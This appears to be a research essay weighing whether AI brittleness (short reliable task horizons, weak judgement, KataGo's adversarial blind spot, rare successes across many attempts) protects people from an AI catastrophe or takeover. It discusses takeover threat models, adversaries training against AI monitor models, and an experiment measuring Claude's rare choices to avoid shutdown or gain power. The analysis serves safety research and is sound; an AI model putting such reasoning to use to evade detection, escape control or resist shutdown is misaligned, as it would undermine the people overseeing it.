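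The gap between the two horizons can be large. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. For Claude Opus 4.5, a few months later, the figures on METR's original set of tasks were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 could do tasks about twice as long as GPT-5 could at a 50 percent success rate, but it was hardly better at 80 percent.

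By May 2026 the best models had outgrown METR's tasks. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's update, which has much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

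### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule that might lie behind the time horizons. Suppose an agent has the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then falls in the way a radioactive sample decays:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

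Here t is the length of the task and h is the half-life, also called the 50 percent horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The agent succeeds a quarter of the time on a task twice that long, and an eighth of the time on one three times as long. Ord suggests this is because a long task may consist of many small ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

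The rule also predicts the horizons for other success rates. The chance of success is 80 percent when 2^(−t/h) = 0.8, which gives t/h = log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32. So the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth.

If Ord's rule held for every kind of task, it would be the best possible support for the second premise. An agent with a half-life of one working week would have a 2^(−50) chance, less than one in a quadrillion, of completing a plan that would take a skilled person 50 weeks. The plan's length alone would make failure almost certain, even if the agent had every skill the plan required. But this protection would disappear quickly if the half-life kept growing. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 25 weeks in about 17 months, and the same plan would then have a one in four chance of success.

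But METR's figures don't fit the rule well. Both models below drop to 80 percent success on shorter tasks than the rule predicts. It puts the 80 percent horizon at 0.32 of the 50 percent horizon, which would be 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, but METR measured 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. For GPT-5, the rule predicts 44 minutes, and METR measured 25, a ratio of 0.18.

The models were less reliable on short tasks than the rule predicts, which suggests a smaller safety margin on long tasks. A curve that falls earlier but still reaches 50 percent at the same point has to be flatter, so it stays higher on long tasks. The table compares Ord's rule with a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two figures for Opus 4.5. The columns give task length as a multiple of the 50 percent horizon.

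| Chance of success | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's half-life rule | 93% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Curve through Opus 4.5's figures | 79% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 31% | 21% |

Ten times the horizon of Opus 4.5 is about 48 hours, far longer than METR could reliably measure at the time, so the last column shouldn't be read as a forecast. It does show how much the protection that task length supposedly provides depends on the choice of curve.

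The most likely reason for the flatter curve is that failures are concentrated in certain tasks. Ord's rule treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard for the agent. Suppose instead that the agent can never do some tasks, whatever their length, and follows Ord's rule on the rest. If the impossible tasks make up 16 percent of the total, the 80 percent horizon is 0.09 times the 50 percent horizon, the same ratio as for Opus 4.5. Other mixtures would also give this ratio, so the 16 percent is only an illustration.

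GPT-5's results give more direct evidence of clustering. METR usually runs an agent on each task six times. It reports that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin flip, only about 3 percent of tasks would have had six identical results. So most of these failures were systematic, at least within six tries.

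OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work show the same pattern. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46 percent of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35 percent of those that would take 4 to 8 hours. Under Ord's rule, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so the rate on the longer tasks should be about 21 percent. In March the figures were 23 and 13 percent, and the rule would have predicted 5 percent for the longer tasks. The kind of work made a bigger difference than its length, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of models but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run them. OpenAI warns that staff choose which tasks to give the agents and may have chosen differently as the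 models improved.

The ratios warrant caution for a statistical reason. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, October 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. The 80 percent horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 fall in that range, where a small difference in a model's skill could move its horizon by many minutes. Part of the mismatch with Ord's rule may therefore come from the tasks instead of the models. This doesn't affect the all-or-nothing results for GPT-5, which don't depend on any curve.

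If failures cluster, a system's average success rate is a poor guide to its chances with a particular plan. A plan that contains a step the system always fails will not work, however short it is. If the system can reliably do every step, the plan's length protects people much less than Ord's rule suggests. Supporting the second premise therefore means identifying something specific that every catastrophic project requires and that AI systems can't do, because it isn't enough to observe that such a project would be long and unusual.

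### Work that nobody can score automatically

The most plausible missing ability is judgement. A program can check the results of METR's original tasks, as it can for the maths and programming problems on which developers have made the most progress. Developers improve models on such problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This training is much harder to use when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded. A long secret plan against humanity would involve many decisions that are hard to check in this way, such as whom to trust and when to act.

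Two tasks in METR's November update required a sense of which ideas are good. Planning a takeover would also take that sense, though neither task resembles a takeover. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

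Ordinary office work is also harder for models than their test scores suggest. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Kelly Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, collected figures from inside AI companies and concluded that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. On METR's chart, by contrast, Mythos Preview succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 4 hours.

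Some of that gap depends on whose time is measured. Employees who know a project may finish a task in a tenth of the time a newcomer needs, so the same task counts as much shorter inside a company. Naam accepts this but argues that the gap is too large for this to explain all of it. In his comparison, projections that extend METR's chart to the newest models were 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's.

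This is good evidence that AI systems still fail at messy work more often than the headline figures suggest, but weaker evidence that the same is true of dangerous work. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, yet it broke into AISI's protected network in all 12 attempts. A network attacker finds out quickly whether something worked, as a programmer does when running a test. How much protection the systems' lack of judgement gives therefore depends on how much of a catastrophic plan offers such quick feedback. Persuading officials or keeping a conspiracy secret for years would offer little.

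### Novices in a laboratory

Today's systems may also be unable to supply the physical work a catastrophe would need. Many people worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, because models do well on written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested whether that knowledge helps with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with access to language models or with the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together represented a demanding piece of virus research. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

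The language models made no clear difference. About four of the participants who had them (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 percent) of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant on any single task either, although the group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five and tended to get further before failing.

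This is probably the clearest result in favour of the second premise. The participants had a source of expert knowledge that could answer any question, and almost all of them still failed, as did people without it. Written descriptions leave out much of what makes laboratory work succeed, such as how a healthy sample looks or how firmly to handle it, and a model that learned mainly from text may not be able to supply that knowledge.

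But the trial can't rule out a useful amount of help. So few people finished that even a doubling of the success rate would have been hard to detect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have lowered a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

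The trial also used models from mid-2025, before Opus 4.5, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to exist. Its participants were novices, and people who already have the practical skills need different help from a model, perhaps with design or planning. A trial in which most people failed at the lab work therefore has little bearing on how much a model would help them.

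## Do the weak spots last as systems improve?

The laboratory trial and the office tasks exposed weaknesses in particular models at particular times. Developers release better models every few months, so the third premise holds only if weaknesses last. The best evidence that some weaknesses last comes from the game of Go, where a program far stronger than any person kept the same weakness through years of further training.

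### A superhuman program with a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the promising moves. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

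Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could look up the network's response to any position while planning. The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, which found a more serious weakness.

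The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97 percent of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Its win rate fell slowly as KataGo searched more, to 82 percent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 percent of 50 games at ten million, where a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs.

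KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate collapses only shortly before the end, often one move before the ring is captured. This bears on titotal's dispute with a reader who argued that a capable system would know its own weaknesses and plan around them. KataGo plans extremely well, but its plans rely on a network that misjudges rings, so its planning doesn't lead it to avoid them.

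Wang and colleagues took a position with a ring of stones and changed one stone to break the ring, to see where in the network the misjudgement arises. A few channels in one layer responded very differently to the two positions, and later training against the attack changed the same channels. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group of stones can survive, and that the method fails on larger groups. If so, the method is a heuristic that works on nearly every group in normal play.

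People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving it nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since beaten four other strong programs in the same way. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

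### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include practice games that started from ring positions. These made up only 0.08 percent of the games, but by May 2023 the adversary could hardly win. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. The adversary began winning again, with a slightly different ring, and took 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

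In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo that had more of this practice, as well as two other defences. The first was nine rounds of training, in each of which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against KataGo. The second was a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small patches, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly and so might avoid a purely local method. The table shows how newly trained adversaries performed.

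| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| More practice (KataGo, May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same version | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
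| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training that adversary took 6 percent as much computing power as training KataGo, and the separately trained adversary in the arms race took less than 5 percent.

The transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional design is not the cause. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5 percent of its games even to the original adversary, which had never played against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training. A program that only plays an opponent with the same misjudgement never loses games because of it.

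The defences did help. The adversary that won 81 percent of games when KataGo had 512 visits won only 4 percent when it had 4,096. Training against any one known attack also took little computing power. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might permanently remove the vulnerability. The newest KataGo in their study dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for later versions.

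These results are the strongest evidence that weak spots outlast large gains in skill. However, KataGo ran into this weakness because an opponent steered it there. For about three years, players who did not know about the weakness got no benefit from it. An AI system carrying out a dangerous plan might likewise never run into its worst weakness unless someone knew how to steer it there.

### What coping with every shift requires

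There is also a mathematical argument that a system built from heuristics must have a weak spot somewhere. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision whose payoff depends on variables linked by cause and effect. A shift is an outside change to these variables, such as fixing one of them at a certain value, and several changes can be mixed at random. The agent learns which shift has happened but gets no further training. Its regret is the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best possible one. The theorem assumes that the regret stays within some limit δ, whatever the shift σ:

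agent's expected payoff under σ ≥ best expected payoff under σ − δ

If this holds for every mixture of such shifts, the agent's decisions contain an approximate causal model of the environment, a description of what affects what and how strongly. Anyone who knows the payoffs can work out this model by observing how the agent decides under each shift. Each probability in the model differs from the true one by at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

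A small example shows how decisions can reveal causes. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat patients without knowing who is ill. Treating an ill patient is worth +1, treating a healthy one is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. An experimenter exposes each patient to an infection with probability q and keeps the others healthy. If an exposed patient falls ill with probability p, treatment is worth 2pq − 1 on average, so a perfect doctor starts treating once q exceeds 1/(2p). If this doctor starts treating at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8. A doctor with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch slightly too early or too late, so the same switch would only show that p is between 0.72 and 0.88.

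An agent whose decisions do not contain a good causal model must therefore exceed the limit on regret under at least one shift. So a store of heuristics that fits only the training distribution will fail under some shift, however large the store grows. The proof excludes a few finely balanced environments and covers only decisions that affect the payoff directly rather than by changing the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect that they can remove the second restriction.

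The theorem does not identify the shift under which an agent will fail. That shift may never occur, or it may be unrelated to any route to catastrophe. The failure may also be small, since regret only slightly above the limit is enough. The theorem is also compatible with heuristics. It concerns the information in an agent's decisions, so a large set of heuristics that together gave good decisions under every shift would count as containing the model, much as many rough neurons in Llama3-8B combine to give an exact difference.

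Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model makes it possible to find low-regret decisions under all such shifts. They argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model. Whether it can do so depends on its training data, because some data fit several causal explanations equally well. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a system without a causal model today to always lack one.

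A later result concerns agents that pursue goals in several steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume that for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Here δ is a failure rate relative to a perfect agent. They show that the agent's choices then determine a world model, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

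√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent succeeds at least half as often as a perfect one (δ = 0.5) on goals of up to 51 steps, its estimate of the probability of a 50% likely outcome can be off by at most 0.14. If it does equally well on goals of up to 5,001 steps, the limit falls to 0.014. Such an agent may often fail at very long tasks, but it must still have learned a good deal about how its environment works.

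But the same formula allows large relative errors about rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the 51-step agent's estimate can be off by almost 0.009, so its model could assign the event a probability of zero or nearly ten times the true value. KataGo's weakness is similar, since an error about a pattern that seldom matters does little harm in ordinary games.

Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the researchers still recovered world models with a low average error. So a system can have a good model of its world and still have weak spots. They add that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

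The original proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a 2026 paper, extends the claim to agents that see only part of it. Richens and colleagues also read their result as a limit on AI, because it makes training a general agent at least as hard as learning how the world works. Where nobody can learn that in advance, an agent has to learn it while acting, at whatever speed the world allows. *Contra EY* relied on a similar point about inventions.

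### Six months on a test of novelty

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a test of the same name for learning on the spot. It consists of small video games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and similarities to existing games. They also checked whether one short program could solve two games, which would mean the games were too alike. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two people finished.

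The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline and squares the ratio, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model, at 0.50 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

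That figure comes from the Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves, and the Standard one is the same for every company's model. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a second harness that lets a model use its developer's own memory features. Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels with that second harness.

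Squaring efficiency could make a modest gain look large, since a model that goes from five times the human number of actions to one and a quarter times rises from 4 percent to 64 percent. But ARC Prize found that models tend either to miss how a game works or to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked it out. Astra also kept compact notes in a notation it invented for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. Such notes are hard to explain as the work of a system that can only apply rules of thumb from its training.

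Some of the earlier weakness came from the test set-up, or harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher with settings that kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a popular comparison, 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, took its two scores from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol.

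Even so, a test score is weak evidence of how a system would handle new situations in the real world. One reason is that models can train on so many similar puzzles that little about the test remains new. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its first two tests. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's number code for colours, although the model's instructions had not mentioned that code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them different from the public ones. A developer could still generate thousands of similar games for training, and outsiders would find that hard to check.

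Success on one unfamiliar game may also be a poor predictor of success on the next. Researchers built harnesses around a few public games and then tested the harnesses on others. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

The games are also simpler than the real world. Nothing changes until the player moves, the rules stay fixed, and each game has a definite end. They have no opponents who adapt to the player, as people would if they discovered an AI's plan against them. ARC Prize describes the games as closed-ended and does not claim that Astra's result amounts to AGI.

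The low score in March, 0.50 percent, deserved just as much caution. *ARC-AGI-3* held that models reason well only in fields that they know thoroughly and in which a program can check the answers. Anyone who took the score as a sign of lasting protection would have had to abandon that view within six months.

The Go and ARC-AGI-3 results are compatible. ARC-AGI-3 measures average performance across unfamiliar games, while the adversaries in Go searched for the single worst case. KataGo also plays superbly on average. Together, the results favour a narrower version of the third premise. Unfamiliarity alone is becoming less of an obstacle for AI systems, but a weakness that an opponent deliberately looks for can survive a great deal of improvement. For such a weakness to protect people, they would probably have to look for it themselves.

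### Using a weak spot in defence

In a conflict with a hostile AI system, people would be in the position of KataGo's adversary, and some of the evidence from Go is encouraging. Finding the ring attack took 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and a person could then carry it out unaided. KataGo's estimates did not reflect the danger until it was too late.

However, the researchers had a copy of KataGo that they could query without limit. A developer has such access to its own models, but a government facing a foreign system, or a stolen and modified one, may not. The ring adversary won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not practiced against. Human players who understood the attack did much better, so defenders without a copy would need to understand why a system fails as well as which inputs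 have fooled it before.

Defenders would also have to know that the weakness was still there. The adversary that beat the latest KataGo did poorly against a much earlier version, and one trained against the earlier version did poorly against later ones. A little training on ring positions was enough to stop the original attack. Defenders would therefore need to retest the weakness after every update and keep it out of the system's training data. But keeping it secret from the developer would leave a known fault in a system that many people might rely on, and a criminal could find it first.

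Defenders would also have to get the system to the weak spot. The rules of Go force KataGo to answer every move, but a system attacking computer networks chooses its own targets, so defenders would have to predict its route and place something along it, such as a decoy. They would also need to know what the system does when it fails, because a malfunctioning system in control of machinery might hurt people, while KataGo only loses a ring of stones.

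Defenders may also be able to exploit a weak spot only once. KataGo lost in the same way repeatedly because its network did not change between games. A system that keeps notes on what went wrong, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, might not make the same mistake twice. Against such a system, defenders would have to succeed on the first attempt and could rehearse only on a copy of it.

Hostile systems could also search for weak spots. Developers and companies increasingly use AI models to monitor other AI models and protect computer networks. An attacker with a copy of one of these models could train against it, as Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo, and the model's brittleness would then make a catastrophe easier to cause.

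## If most attempts fail, is one success enough?

A system that nearly always fails outside its training may still succeed occasionally. The fourth premise of the brittleness argument is that these rare successes do not matter. The usual reply is that one success is enough, however many attempts fail, because nobody can undo a catastrophe.

The reply is right about any single harm that is large and irreversible. How much it weakens the argument depends on how many attempts there will be, whether the same obstacle stops all of them, and what people do when they notice a failed one. Simple arithmetic shows how much each of these matters, and two incidents in mid-2026 give a rough idea of how good people are at noticing failed attempts.

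### Fifty steps and a second try

Suppose a plan has 50 steps that all have to work, and a system succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plan works is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. This looks reassuring, because even a system that rarely fails at a single step would usually fail at the plan. Ord's half-life rule assumes the same kind of constant risk.

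If the system can retry any failed step once, a step stops the plan only when both tries fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time. The whole plan's chance of success rises to 0.9975^50, or about 88 percent. With two retries per step, it is above 99 percent.

Unlike the first calculation, the second assumes that the system detects when a step has failed and can still try again. If it detects only half of its failures, the plan works about 26 percent of the time.

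The second try must also be as likely to work as the first, which is true of random failures but not of systematic ones. Suppose one failure in five is systematic, so that at 1 percent of steps the system lacks something it needs and will fail however often it tries. One repeat per step then raises the plan's chance of success to about 56 percent, and no number of repeats can raise it above 0.99^50, about 61 percent. If all the failures are systematic, repeats don't help and the chance stays at 8 percent.

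So the length of a plan protects well against a system that can't check its own work, but much less against one that mostly makes slips and can see them, as a network attacker usually can.

### A thousand attempts at the whole plan

A system that fails at a plan may also start the whole plan again, or another copy of it may. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

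1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1 percent, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. But the chance that a thousand attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. People usually have this calculation in mind when they say one success is enough.

The answer changes a lot if the failures have a common cause. Suppose a company has built one of ten equally likely kinds of system, and nobody knows which. Nine kinds always fail because they lack something the plan requires, and the tenth succeeds 1 percent of the time. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1 percent, but if every attempt comes from the company's system, the chance of at least one success levels off at 10 percent as attempts increase.

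| Attempts | Every attempt has a 0.1% chance | One kind in ten has a 1% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

The right-hand column depends on all the attempts sharing one system's limitations. If each attempt came from a different system, drawn at random from the ten kinds, about a hundred of the thousand attempts would come from capable systems, and the chance of at least one success would return to 63 percent. The real situation is between these two cases. A company runs many copies of one model, which all share the same limitations, but several companies build models and replace them every few months, so attempts start coming from new systems fairly often.

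### What repeated attempts do for language models

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave weak models up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of harmless, easily scored problems. They recorded coverage, the share of problems a model solved at least once. The table compares some of their results with the simple formula, which treats every problem as equally hard.

| Model and problems | Tries | Solved with one try | Solved at least once | Simple formula |
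|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software repairs | 250 | 15.9% | 56% | nearly 100% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% | about 86% |
| Pythia-160M, competition maths | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% | nearly 100% |

Gemma-2B solved over 300 times as many contest problems with 10,000 tries as with one. With 250 tries at each software problem, the DeepSeek model beat the best system of the time, which solved 43 percent with one try each. Yet all three results fall well short of the formula, because successes are concentrated in some problems while nearly every try at others fails. The maths result also includes lucky guesses, since only the final answer had to be right, though a lucky guess would count in a catastrophe too.

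None of eight Pythia models solved any programming-contest problem, even with 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code. If so, the failures were systematic, and more tries would not have helped.

To get the right prediction, one has to work out the formula for each problem separately and then take the average. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes the chance of at least one success in k tries as

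1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^k

where pᵢ is the chance of solving problem i in one try. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the simple formula, which uses one average p for everything, always gives a figure that is too high unless all the problems are equally hard. As the number of tries grows, coverage approaches the share of problems that the model can solve at all, and it can never exceed that share.

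The hard problems also slow the progress toward that limit. If all problems were equally hard, each halving of the share still unsolved would take the same number of extra tries. In many real data sets, that share instead shrinks as k^(−α), where k is the number of tries, so each halving requires multiplying the tries by 2^(1/α), or about ten when α = 0.3.

A second result from Bay and Yearick supports the other side. They used records of a small model that had tried 500 maths problems 256 times each, in five separate sessions. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions, so repeated tries at the same problem behaved almost exactly like independent draws. The simple formula may therefore be about right for a single fixed plan, as long as p is that plan's chance of success rather than an average over many plans. An agent that works for days might behave differently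 from a small model answering maths questions.

Ordinary tests rarely show how much more often a system would succeed if it had more tries. If a system tries each of many tasks once and succeeds on 0.1 percent of them, it might solve about 63 percent with a thousand tries per task, provided the tasks are all equally hard. But if it always solves one task in a thousand and never solves the others, it would still solve only 0.1 percent. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a test with n tries per task leaves a range of possible success rates for any larger number of tries, and that adding more tasks does not remove the range. METR's six runs per task, for example, provide little evidence about what would happen with a thousand. Forecasters can narrow the range by assuming that difficulty follows a certain curve, but the forecast then depends on whether that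 assumption is right.

A model that produces 10,000 answers, one of them right, must also identify the right one for that answer to be useful. With 100 tries per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 82.9 percent of maths problems, and with 10,000 tries it did so for 98.44 percent. When Brown and colleagues chose one answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, without knowing which was right, the biggest improvement over the same range was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent of problems.

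This obstacle would protect people against some plans more than others. An attacker who breaks into a computer knows at once that the attempt worked. A system that had to choose among thousands of designs for a weapon without testing them would probably choose a bad one. It could test designs in the real world, but then people might notice its failures.

### Forecasting the rarest answers

So far, we have assumed that each system has a fixed chance of success at a given plan. In practice, attempts take place in different circumstances, some much more favourable than others. A larger number of attempts will therefore include more opportunities, and the best of them will be better.

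Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied this effect in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before release, while the public sends billions a day. To find out what a small test can reveal about rare behaviour, the researchers measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a specified behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will look safe to almost anyone who tries it once.

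They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Then, for large n,

−log Q(n) ≈ c · n^(−b)

where c and b are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest queries in a small test. For example, suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^(−8), and the riskiest in a thousand has one of 10^(−4). The exponent has halved, and it halves again with every further tenfold increase. The riskiest query in ten thousand would then reach 1 percent, and the riskiest in a hundred thousand would reach 10 percent. I.e., a behaviour that seemed practically impossible in the small test becomes fairly likely for at least one query in the large one.

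To test the forecasts, researchers used a model to write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then measured how likely each request was to draw a particular harmful answer from several Claude models from 2024. From tests on 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and those from 900 requests to 90,000 did so 86 percent of the time. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low, which is the worse mistake for safety, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

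Jones and colleagues also calculated the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when someone tries each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one of many queries elicits a harmful answer could be high even when no single query was likely to. So the reply that one success is enough holds for harmful answers. A person who wants such an answer and can send enough requests will eventually get it, unless someone stops them.

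In a further experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, like those a company writes when it turns a model into a product. The questions included options such as avoiding a shutdown or gaining power. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an option under any set of instructions were off by 0.05 on average. A developer most needs a forecast when no instructions in the small test made the bad option the more likely one, and in those cases the average error was 0.14.

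These experiments concern single answers, and one harmful answer is far from a catastrophe. The larger tests were also at most a thousand times the size of the small ones, and the queries in both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues point out that they did not study distribution shift, so their results do not show how much more common a system's rare successes would become in unfamiliar conditions. The results do show that even if every attempt fails in a small test, that is a poor reason for confidence at a much larger scale.

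### When a failure ends the series

The 63 percent chance in a thousand attempts assumes that nobody does anything after the first 999 failures. But a burglar who rattles the wrong door may wake the owner. Suppose that a system's attempts come one after another without limit, that people catch each failed attempt with probability d, and that catching one ends the series for good. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, or fails unnoticed with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), in which case the system is back where it started. If E is the chance of eventual success,

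E = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)E

and therefore

E = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 0.1 percent, the result is about 1 percent if people catch one failure in ten, about 9 percent if they catch one in a hundred, and about 50 percent if they catch one in a thousand. When p is much smaller than d, the result is close to p divided by d. Even fairly poor detection is therefore a strong defence against a system that rarely succeeds, because such a system will usually fail many times first and each failure may expose it. This is the strongest argument for the fourth premise, since brittleness lowers p and clumsy failures may also raise d.

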